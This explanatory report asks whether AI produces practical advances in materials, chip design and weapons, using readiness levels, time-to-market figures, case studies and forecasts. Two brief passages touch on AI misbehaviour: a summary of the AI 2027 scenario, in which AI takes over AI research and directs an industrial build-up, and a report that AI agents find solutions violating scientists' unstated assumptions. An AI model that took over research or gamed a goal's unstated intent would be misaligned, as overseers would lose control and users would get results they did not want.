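# Evidence that AI systems produce practical advances in hardware, materials and military technology

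## What is being asked, and how a physical technology gets from idea to use

Researchers and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to design materials, computer chips and weapons, as well as to write software and prove theorems. By December 2026 AI systems had settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and a computer program could check every step of many of the proofs. Comparable results in physical technology are fewer and harder to judge, because somebody has to make the thing and test it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counted about 80,000 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, but described the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short. Experiments are expensive and slow, and AI systems propose far more than scientists can test.

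The question is whether AI also produces practical advances: physical products or processes that exist, are new, beat the best available alternative on a measure users care about, and can be made at a usable cost. Forecasters care because much of the economy consists of making and moving physical things, so AI's effect on industry depends on whether results achieved on a computer lead to improvements in factories. Chips also matter because AI runs on them, so an AI system that improved them would increase the computing power available for developing later AI systems. A state that used AI to develop better weapons some years before its rivals would gain a military advantage that tests of language models would not reveal.

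### Four roles for AI

The word "AI" covers four different jobs here, and success in one is little evidence of success in another.

A specialised model can predict properties such as a crystal's stability or hardness from the arrangement of its atoms, and researchers use these estimates to screen long lists. *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* (Khan, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted about 381,000 stable crystals this way. A generative model, such as Microsoft's MatterGen, works in reverse. The engineer specifies a property, such as a certain magnetic density, and the model proposes structures that might have it. Both kinds of model produce candidates, which are materials or designs that nobody has yet made. Khan observes that generating candidates has become easy, but physically making them is still difficult.

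An AI agent, a language model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself, can run a whole research or engineering workflow. Stanford HAI lists ChemAgents, a system in which a language model controls a robotic platform that synthesises chemicals and adjusts the recipe. In chip design, an agent might write a block of the design, simulate it and correct the errors.

Finally, AI can be part of the product, as in a drone that recognises its target and steers itself after losing the radio link. Surveys of AI in science tend to leave this role out because they focus on research. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (Peivaste, Belouettar and colleagues, 2026) reviews uses across a material's whole life, from predicting properties and tuning manufacturing processes to tracking materials through to recycling. In all of these, AI is a tool that people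 apply to the material rather than a working part of the product. When AI is built into a drone, testers can compare how the drone performs with the AI switched on and off. But a finished alloy behaves the same whoever or whatever proposed it, so evidence of AI's share in it has to come from the project's history.

### The readiness scale

Engineers commonly describe how far a technology has come using technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA devised and defence ministries adopted. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gives the current definitions. At level 1 scientists have observed a basic principle, and at level 2 they have an application on paper. Laboratory work to test the idea begins at level 3. Components work together in a laboratory at level 4 and in a more realistic setting at level 5. A prototype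 works in a simulated or similarly relevant environment at level 6 and in a real operating environment, such as an aircraft, at level 7. At level 8 the final system has passed its qualifying tests, and at level 9 it has worked on missions.

For example, a new battery material that exists only as a computation is at level 2, however good the computation is. A small test cell on a bench would bring it to level 3 or 4, a prototype battery flying in a drone to level 7, and a battery that has powered drones through actual missions to level 9.

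### From computed candidate to material in use

Most computed candidates rely on density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a material's energy and properties. The exact equations for many interacting electrons are too hard to solve for a real solid. DFT instead uses the density of electrons at each point in space and approximates the difficult part of their interaction. For table salt, a researcher enters the positions of the sodium and chlorine atoms and obtains the energy of the crystal. Repeating the calculation with the atoms slightly closer together or further apart gives the spacing with the lowest energy, which researchers can check against X-ray measurements. Many AI models in this field learn from DFT results, so a systematic error in DFT passes into their predictions.

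A compound's stability depends on how its energy compares with that of other compounds its atoms could form. Energy above the hull measures how much less stable a computed compound is than the most stable mixture of competing compounds. The hull is the line that joins the lowest energies on a plot of energy against composition. Suppose a candidate contains elements A and B in equal parts, and its atoms have an average energy of −0.42 electronvolts relative to the pure elements. A mixture of two known compounds, A₃B at −0.40 and AB₃ at −0.50, could contain the same atoms at an average of −0.45. The candidate is therefore 0.03 electronvolts per atom above the hull and could in principle lower its energy by separating into the other two. A material with a small positive value can still exist. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at room pressure, but it lasts because its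 atoms cannot easily rearrange. Even a value of zero does not show how to make a material.

The recipe and the steps after it make up most of the pipeline. *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the pipeline into four stages and matches them to readiness levels. The durations and costs in the table come from interviews with 121 industry experts, which NIST commissioned for a later study, *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (2018).

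| Stage | The stage ends when | Readiness levels | Average years | Projects entering per material deployed | Relative cost per project per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | researchers have identified a candidate composition or structure | 1–3 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| Development | a composition and a way of making it are ready for commercial scale | 4–6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Manufacturing | the production process, the product and its standards are final | 7–8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 16.5 |
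| Deployment | the first commercial product contains the material | 9 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |

Physical testing starts in the design stage, with bench experiments alongside the modelling, and increases in later stages. In development, chemists synthesise the material, test whether it suits its intended use, and move from laboratory batches to a pilot plant. Manufacturers then run trials to check whether full-scale equipment makes the same product as the pilot plant.

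The whole path takes 10.2 years on average. If AI made the design stage instant and free and changed nothing else, 7.6 years would remain. Multiplying projects, years and cost in each row puts design at roughly a fifth of the spending behind one deployed material, and manufacturing at about a third. A larger gain would require AI to propose candidates that fail less often, or to speed up synthesis and scale-up. These figures are estimates from memory and judgement, and they predate the current AI models, but they are firmer than the popular rule that a new material needs twenty years. *Faster*, a paper from Ames National Laboratory in Iowa, traces that rule to an article by Tom Eagar with nine historical examples. The lithium-ion battery is often used to illustrate it, and the National Academies repeat the account that the battery took from the mid-1970s to the late 1990s. That account measures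 the time to wide adoption, whereas NIST measures only to the first commercial use.

By NIST's averages, a composition that researchers settled on in 2024 would reach its first commercial product around 2031 or 2032. The absence of AI-designed materials from the market in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the models. For now, most of the useful evidence has to come from synthesis, measurement and pilot production.

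### From specification to working chip

A chip begins as a specification of what it must compute, how fast, and on how much power. Architects divide the work among blocks, and engineers describe each block in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which defines its logic. One line of RTL might specify that on every clock tick the circuit adds the numbers in two registers and stores the sum in a third. Software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates. During layout, engineers and their tools place every gate on the chip and route the wires between them. Alongside these steps, engineers carry out verification, the search for errors in function and timing.

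Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. Until the first chips come back and engineers switch them on, they can test the design only in simulation or on other hardware that imitates it. They usually label this first version A0. If it has a fault, they correct the design and order a new revision, called a stepping. A revision that changes only the wiring layers is often labelled A1, and one that also changes the transistors is often labelled B0.

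Each round is slow and expensive. A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a finished chip, which may not work, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2025). EMSNow gives similar times, with an average of 12 weeks to process the silicon wafer, 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, and up to 26 weeks for the finished chip. ECIA, an association of the electronic components industry, estimates that final assembly and testing take four to eight weeks of a similar schedule. Bringing a new process up to good yields takes around 24 more weeks, according to EMSNow. Synopsys' *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025) reports that at least 58% of application-specific chips needed a repeat round in 2024, though Synopsys sells design tools and benefits from the impression that design is hard.

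Estimates of what it costs to design a chip differ several-fold. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives about $30 million for a leading chip in 2006 and over $540 million for one in 2020, made on the 5-nanometre manufacturing generation (smaller numbers denote newer generations). Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* pointed out that earlier estimates of this kind had later dropped steeply, and that a similar drop would bring the cost to about $280 million for a 5-nanometre chip and $160 million for a 7-nanometre one. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that start-ups the firm had worked with produced 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software and tape-out. A claim that AI has halved the cost of designing a chip therefore means little without the starting figure.

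Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an estimate of $725 million for a large 2-nanometre chip, of which about $314 million goes to software and about $154 million to verification. That leaves only about a third for everything else, including the layout work for which AI tools first drew attention.

Even so, if AI tools are making chips better, the improvement should begin to appear in manufactured chips years before a similar improvement could appear in the materials market. Synopsys puts the interval between AI chip releases at 12 months, down from 18–24 months, and OpenAI reports that its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Manufacturing adds half a year, so a new design method can have its first physical test within about 15 months.

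### From design to combat

A weapon starts from a military requirement. Contractors design a system to meet it and build prototypes. Testers check the prototypes against the technical specification, and then trained troops try them under conditions close to those of a mission. Procurement officials decide on full-rate production, and units receive the weapon and learn to maintain it. The weapon reaches initial operational capability when some units can operate and maintain it.

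GAO tracks how long this takes for the 104 costliest American military programmes, on which the Department of Defense plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The 43 major programmes that had reached initial capability took 132 months (11 years) on average. Another 17 expected to take 149 months, and GAO considers further delays likely. Some programmes end before their products enter regular use, as the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle programme did after more than seven years of development. These figures are for aircraft, ships and missiles, and armies at war buy and modify small drones far faster.

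Much of the delay comes from technology that was not ready. The Department also has a rapid pathway, meant to take five years. Of the 40 programmes on it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with technologies at readiness level 6 or lower, some at 3 or 4. The F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and moved to full-rate production within five years. Even if an AI system shortened the design phase, a technology would still need prototypes and range tests to get from level 4 to level 7, and poor test results and faulty software already delay programmes at that stage.

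Under GAO's definition, a weapon can reach level 9, the top of the scale, by succeeding in operational tests under mission conditions, before any enemy has tried to jam, deceive or shoot it down. Combat is a further test, and it can come early for AI inside the product. A new recognition model can go into a drone already in service without a new airframe or factory, and the unit that flies it may learn within weeks whether the drone hits its targets more often.

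## What counts as a practical advance

A result is a practical advance if it exists, is new, has an advantage over the best alternative, and costs little enough to be used. Attribution is a separate question about which part of the result would have been missing, later or worse without AI.

### Passing three conditions and failing the fourth

Each condition is necessary because a result can meet the other three without it. For example, *Oryx, el cohete reutilizable de Aspire Space* (Marín, 2026) describes a start-up's plan for a fully reusable rocket that would carry cargo to orbit for $200 per kilogram. If built as planned, Oryx would be new, affordable and much cheaper to use than present rockets. But it does not exist yet, and its first launch is planned for 2030.

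A result can meet every criterion for a practical advance except novelty. Suppose an engineer asks a model for the strongest magnet a factory could make cheaply and gets the neodymium alloy that factories have sold since the 1980s. The alloy exists, is stronger than its rivals and is reasonably priced, but the model has only rediscovered it.

The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, failed on usefulness. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a study of sudden jumps in technology, found that the gun's shells rose about 25 miles, when the previous known record was about 1 mile. Germany could afford to build and fire the gun, but it was a poor weapon because its shells carried little explosive and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Whether it failed depends partly on the measure, since Germany's aim was to frighten Parisians. The usefulness of the first transatlantic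 telegraph cable, of 1858, similarly depended on the length of the message. The cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, which was far faster than a ship, but a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Anyone who claims an advance therefore has to say who the users are and what they want.

The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, failed on cost. It could carry more than its rivals, but its owners never filled the holds, and Grace notes that it ran at a deficit for years. They eventually sold it, and in 1866 the new owners used it to lay the second transatlantic cable, which met all four conditions.

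### Five hard cases

Suppose a model finds a magnetic material of record strength that costs $1,000 per gram. The material would cost $1 million for a motor that needs a kilogram, but $1 for a sensor that needs a milligram, so it is a practical advance only for the sensor. An expensive first sample can still matter to science because it may lead to better materials. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that superconducted, or carried current without resistance, at around 30 kelvin. That was hardly warmer than earlier materials, but by 1988 related compounds had reached about 125 kelvin. The 1986 result was a great scientific advance, but it gave nobody a better product at the time, so scientific and practical advances should be counted separately.

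A second case is a compound that chemists have known for decades, which a model identifies as a good battery electrolyte, the material that carries ions between the electrodes. If batteries made with it outperform the best on sale at a similar price, they are a practical advance, though it would be wrong to announce a new material. The batteries count even if the model merely pointed to an entry in a database and anyone could have run the test, because the user still gets a better battery. AI deserves less credit, however, if somebody was already about to run that test.

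Software that makes existing chips run faster is harder to classify, but it belongs with advances in software rather than hardware. For its Jalapeño chip, OpenAI used AI to write kernels, the small programs that perform a model's heaviest arithmetic. On selected parts of one language model, these kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels by human experts, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Jalapeno Chip Is Outperforming Nvidia, AMD And Google Chips, SemiAnalysis Says*. The whole model would speed up less. If those parts took 40% of the running time and became 1.8 times as fast, the whole would run about 22% faster. That would be a practical gain for a data-centre owner, who could get 22% more output from the same electricity. But an engineer can measure the gain within minutes by running the code, and nobody has to manufacture anything, so counting it here would blur the question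 of whether AI's success in software extends to physical technology.

If an AI tool makes one block of an otherwise human-designed chip 10% smaller, and that block fills a twentieth of the chip, the whole chip shrinks by 0.5%. The manufacturer, who is also a user of the design, gets slightly more chips per wafer, although a buyer would not notice the change and could fairly argue that it therefore fails the third condition. The smaller block is a small practical advance if the finished chip works and the saving remains after layout, but it does not justify saying that AI designed a better chip.

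The last case is an old drone with a new AI autopilot. It counts if the modified drone completes more missions than the same drone with its former controls, at a price its users can pay. The autopilot is software, as are the faster kernels excluded above, but it can qualify because it has to be tested in flight. Running its code on a computer cannot establish how the drone will cope with wind, smoke or jamming. Software that controls a factory furnace is a borderline case, but it can qualify because it also has to be tested on the physical equipment.

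### Which systems count as AI

Attribution also depends on what counts as AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include search and optimisation methods, and expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have written down. They exclude "classical heuristics", such as trial-and-error strategies, and programs that only execute rules written by people. The included and excluded categories overlap. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, adds that the Commission excludes some machine learning merely because a basic statistical rule could perform as well.

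An antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission falls in the overlap. Linden, Hornby and colleagues designed it with an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate was a short list of instructions for building a wire antenna, such as "extend the wire by this length" or "turn by this angle". The program scored each antenna on its simulated performance, kept the better candidates, varied them and repeated the process. The engineers had decided what kind of antenna to search for and how to score it, combining how well the antenna matched the radio electrically with how strong its signal was in the required directions.

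When NASA changed the mission's orbit, the first design no longer met the requirements. The team changed the scoring and restricted the search to a single unbranched wire, and in less than a month it had a new antenna, which flew on 22 March 2006. A contractor had also designed an antenna by conventional methods. In tests on a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each kind together achieved 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the conventional one about five. However, the published measurements are labelled as those of a different evolved design from the one that flew.

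The antenna therefore existed, was new, beat its alternative and took less work, though it was compared with one contractor's design rather than the best antenna anyone could have built. A NASA press release carried by SpaceNews called the program "AI software", while Linden and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm. The program can reasonably be called AI in the broad sense because no person specified the antenna's shape, but it had learned nothing from data. Its success is evidence that automated search works where engineers have a fast and accurate simulator, but it provides little evidence about the language models of 2026.

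LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, is a harder case because accounts of its method conflict. Its software, Noyron, turns a specification such as thrust into a complete rocket engine design ready for 3D printing. In an interview with 3D ADEPT Media in February 2026, the co-founder Lin Kayser said that Noyron, unlike ChatGPT, consists of "algorithms, physics, logic, and rules" and always gives the same output for the same input. But Fast Company Middle East's *This AI can think like an engineer* reports Kayser describing a system that uses machine learning. The University of Sheffield, a partner on the first engine, called the engine "AI designed" and said the process was free of human intervention, though its own team had given LEAP 71 practical feedback during the code's development.

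If Kayser's more recent description is right, Noyron is at most an expert system, and whether the Commission's guidelines cover it depends on whether it reasons from its rules or simply executes them. Its engines should not count as evidence about AI that learns, because a method that relies on rules people wrote gives no reason to expect that better learned models will produce better engines. Some people would object that this penalises a company for building software that engineers can inspect, but leaving the engines out does not imply that they are any worse.

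The engines are real. Airborne Engineering's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), a notice from the test site, confirms that the first ran at 5 kilonewtons of thrust. Two later engines, of 20 kilonewtons each, went from specification to ignition in under three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. In March 2026 Aspire Space (2026), the start-up behind Oryx, announced that a manufacturer had printed a 200-kilonewton engine in 289 hours. Marín wrote in October that this engine had not yet been fired.

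A successful firing shows that an engine works, but not that it uses less fuel, weighs less or lasts longer than a conventional one. Developing an engine in three weeks would be a large improvement in process if the engine proved competitive. One customer, the European space firm The Exploration Company, is paying to license the rocket version of Noyron for five years and will check every design by its own procedures, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*.

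### Breakthroughs and increments

The word "breakthrough" needs a yardstick, because a 50% gain is routine in some fields and astonishing in others. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from the research group for which Grace wrote, measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. Where a field improves by a steady percentage each year, the formula is:

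years of progress = ln(new performance ÷ old performance) ÷ ln(1 + usual yearly gain)

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* classifies a jump as moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress and as large if it equals at least 100. Ten years is a sensible minimum for a breakthrough here, and anything smaller is an incremental advance.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, for example, has 1.5 to 1.9 times the output per kilowatt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, depending on the language model and the system compared, according to Avcıoğlu (2026), *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems*. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 1.5-fold gain takes 1.2 years (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 1.4) and a 1.9-fold gain takes 1.9 years. Blackwell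 was still an upcoming product in October 2024 and OpenAI published these results in August 2026, so the usual rate of improvement would by itself account for much of the gain.

Jalapeño is an incremental advance by this test, because a ten-year jump would have required a 29-fold gain. A chip engineer might find that threshold far too high and call a threefold gain in one generation a breakthrough. A threefold gain equals 3.3 years of progress on Epoch AI's trend, and reporting the number of years lets readers apply their own threshold. The calculation is approximate because the trend is for arithmetic operations per watt, while OpenAI measured the output of whole language models, which also depends on memory and software. OpenAI also did not test Jalapeño against Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, so the best alternative may be stronger than the one in the calculation.

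The choice of trend can matter even more. Grace calculates that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing steadily, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating, as the records for warships suggest. The Paris Gun also achieved a huge jump in altitude but was a poor weapon. A result should therefore meet the four conditions before anyone asks whether it is a breakthrough.

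### Grades of evidence

Readiness levels describe how mature a technology is, but a mature product can still be worse than its rivals. The grades below therefore also compare each product with its rivals. LEAP 71's 200-kilonewton engine was a physical sample in October 2026, and its smaller engines had passed a working test. The Jalapeño chip had gone further, because Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) tested it in OpenAI's laboratories and reported in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that it was ahead of every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. A product can skip a grade, as the ST5 antenna did when it reached real use without mass production because the mission needed only a few. The 1858 cable also reached real use, but failed after about a month.

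| Grade | Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed candidate | A model proposes a design and a calculation or simulation supports it | The design meets the criteria on paper | That anyone can make it, and that the calculation is right |
| Physical sample | Somebody makes the material, chip or device and confirms that it matches the design | It can exist | That it has the predicted performance |
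| Working test | Measurements show the predicted performance, preferably in more than one sample | It works under test conditions | That it beats what users already have |
| Fair comparison | Outside testers compare it with the best available alternative under equal conditions | It is better on the chosen measure | Its cost, its lifetime and its performance elsewhere |
| Repeatable production | A factory makes it in the quantity users need, with known costs and failure rates | Users could obtain it at a usable cost | That it works in their hands |
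| First real use | Users operate it in its intended setting | It works outside the test site | That it lasts, and that opponents or competitors cannot soon overcome its advantage |
| Sustained use | Users keep buying or operating it when they could choose something else | It is a practical advance for those users | How much of the result is due to AI |

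## Whether success in software and mathematics carries over to physical technology

Some argue that AI models able to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades will still not design better batteries and engines, or at least not soon. Their argument has four premises. People can check code and proofs immediately and at little cost. Physical tests are slow and expensive. Much practical knowledge is unwritten, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Manufacturing and approval determine how soon a finished design reaches its users. All four premises are at least partly true, but people disagree about how far AI can overcome these obstacles.

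### The cost of checking an answer

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used these checks to train AlphaProof, a system that solves mathematical problems. AlphaProof worked on millions of problems over several weeks, and every proof that passed the check helped train it for harder ones. No chemistry laboratory could make and measure millions of compounds in a few weeks, so a model that proposes materials has far fewer real results to learn from.

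Fast checking also makes a low success rate practical. In October 2026 OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given its model, a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per success. A chip company with the same success rate would need about 11 tape-outs to get one working chip. At $20 million and six months each, they would cost more than $200 million and take over five years if the company made them one after another.

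Even in mathematics, automatic checking is incomplete, because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the original problem was translated correctly. A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42% of OpenAI's results, but Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, some agents have produced valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Still, an expert can compare the two statements on paper, which is much easier than running an experiment.

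The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that the methods behind that proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". A battery's capacity can be tested as definitely as a proof, but a method that learns from millions of results also needs tests that are cheap and fast. Defector's opinion piece *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* accordingly predicts that AI will master deductive fields before experimental ones. Chip design is somewhere in between, because engineers can simulate a circuit in detail before they pay a factory to make it.

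### Getting by with fewer tests

The main objection is that better reasoning reduces the need for tests. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several ways this could happen. A sufficiently capable AI could find the answer in existing data, or learn in simulation, as some robots do. It could replace a slow test with a faster one that is about as reliable, or run many crude tests at once. It could also build a device that works under any of several theories, without testing which one is true.

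The best evidence that success in software and mathematics carries over to physical technology comes from biology. Finding the shape of one protein in a laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2018, Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold model predicted shapes better than its rivals, but not accurately enough to be useful. By 2020 its successor was accurate to about the size of an atom. A public database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so biologists can often look up a shape instead of running an experiment.

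Kohli explains that protein folding suited AI because it had a clear measure of success and decades of careful experimental data. Many engineering problems have neither. For example, few laboratories have measured how new alloys deform over ten years in a hot turbine, so a model has little data to learn from. Simulation can supply the missing data only where it is accurate enough. A simulator with a typical error of 10% will not reliably identify a design that is 3% better.

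Robot laboratories offer another way to save time. Kohli mentions two in the United States, at Lawrence Berkeley and Argonne national laboratories, and says such laboratories are speeding up the making and testing of materials but still have further to go. They help mainly by running many tests side by side, which does little to speed up a slow test. Testing a battery through 1,000 cycles, with two hours to charge and two to discharge, takes about five and a half months. Ten machines could test ten batteries in that time, but the first result would arrive no sooner. A model that could predict the battery's lifetime from its first 100 cycles would cut the wait to 17 days, though researchers would have to run some batteries to the end to check its predictions.

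If Anyone Builds It also cites historical examples. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. This shows that capable people can remove a bottleneck, but the project still took 13 years. According to the same page, a careful thinker could have accepted Einstein's theory of general relativity before astronomers tested it on new data during the eclipse of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Engineers seldom have this advantage, because general relativity is the same everywhere, whereas the strength of a steel beam depends on impurities and tiny cracks that differ from one factory to the next.

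### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A published recipe for a ceramic might give the temperature and heating time but omit that the powder must first dry overnight. A new chemist would learn this step from a colleague, which a model trained only on the paper can't do. An essay from the Cosmos Institute argues that a language model trained on the technical literature would learn what worked, but not the full story of why and how. Dasey adds in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* that scientists publish what works and leave thousands of failed experiments in their notebooks. A model trained mostly on successes has little chance to learn which small changes would have made them fail.

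Some of the missing knowledge is about what people want. Kohli reports that AI agents tend to find solutions that violate assumptions the scientists made but did not state in the problem. An engineer who asks for a lighter drone battery may not think to add that it must survive a hard landing.

AI agents that run their own experiments could recover part of this knowledge. If 95 of 100 attempts at a synthesis fail, a human team might publish only the five that worked, while an automated laboratory can keep the temperatures, times and measurements for all 100. An agent can then use the failures to choose its next attempt. This works well for unpublished failures but less well for unwritten skill, because the records cover only what the instruments measure, and a recipe that works in a small laboratory furnace may fail in a large industrial one.

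*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that factory workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and give advice. The recordings would also capture some of what experienced workers know but have never written down. It is unclear whether workers would accept this.

### Factories and approvals

A design that has passed its tests still needs a factory, and often a regulator's permission. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. The makers of self-driving cars, for example, have to wait for data on failures on real roads before they can correct them, and the public may not want to take part in the experiment.

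The need for factories and approvals will probably slow progress most in materials, which may need new plants and years of safety testing. It will probably slow chips less, because existing factories can make them. It will probably have little effect on software for drones already in service, because an army at war has strong reasons to accept the risk of faster approval.

### What Amdahl's law implies

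Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised to work out the benefit of using several processors at once, shows how much the slow steps matter. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If design takes 30% of a project's time and physical tests take 70%, using AI to make design ten times faster gives an overall speedup, S, of 1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.70), or 1.37. Even instant design would give only 1.43. If AI makes design ten times faster and also halves the time spent on tests, S is 1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.35), or 2.63. Halving the test time alone would give 1.54, more than instant design alone.

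The dispute is therefore largely over whether AI reduces the number of tests needed. If 5% of a laboratory's candidates succeed, it needs an average of 20 tests to get one success, and a model that raised the success rate to 10% would halve that. A model that only produces more candidates does not help, and could make the project longer if researchers feel obliged to test them.

The same arithmetic applies within mathematics. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates a productivity gain of about 50% from AI, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. If the steps that AI speeds up now take almost no time, they must have been about a third of the work, since 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) is 1.5. But p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, can change. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of computing each,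 because the model did nearly all of the work of finding a proof and did not have to wait for a mathematician. In physical technology, p can approach 1 only if machines also carry out the tests, and even then each battery charge and discharge cycle would take as long as before.

The formula measures only speed. If a project takes just as long with AI but produces a battery that stores twice as much energy, S is 1, although users gain a great deal.

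### Forecasts for the physical economy

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, are among the forecasters more optimistic about speed, but they accept much of the argument for delay. They expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots, though they think it will start later than the rapid self-improvement of AI software and proceed more slowly at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, whereas millions of robots would take years to build. They also say that some technologies may not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure to run enough experiments.

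In their first stage, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms, and two for office workers who move to manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the number of robots doubles in roughly a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. In the third, very small machines build things atom by atom, and the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

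Davidson and Hadshar call this a rough research note, and the tenfold figure is weak evidence about new technology. It concerns the quantity of goods, and a factory could make ten times as many batteries without improving their design. More output would still help indirectly by supplying more laboratories and test rigs. The factor of three comes from the gap between the best firms and average ones, part of which may be due to better equipment. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software, but this would not establish how soon the growth would start.

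*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a similar order of events on a short timetable. AI takes over AI research during 2027, and the resulting superintelligent systems then direct a rapid build-up of robots and factories. The scenario depends on AI finding ways around slow experiments, so anyone who thinks tests will remain the bottleneck should expect the industrial build-up to take much longer than the takeover of AI research.

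Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption by users happen at different speeds. Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system and would still apply if AI learned to improve itself.

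This is a persuasive account of why a whole economy changes slowly, but it is less informative about a single product. One manufacturer can sell a better chip, or one army can use a better drone, long before most firms have adopted AI. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how different superintelligent AI would be from earlier technologies. That could be true even if the changes came slowly, so the reply does not establish how long physical development would take.

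### The contrast with mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open mathematical problems in the previous few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Materials science has had no comparable run of results, and Stanford HAI's list of experimentally confirmed discoveries was still short in 2026.

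The contrast is good evidence that excellent reasoning does not by itself produce quick results in the physical world. If reasoning had been the only thing limiting materials science, the field should have improved somewhat by now, at least by producing many new materials that work in the laboratory. But the contrast is poor evidence that AI will fail at materials in the longer run. Even six months is only about a fifth of the 2.6 years that NIST gives for the design stage alone, so a project that began with the models of mid-2026 would normally still be looking for its composition.

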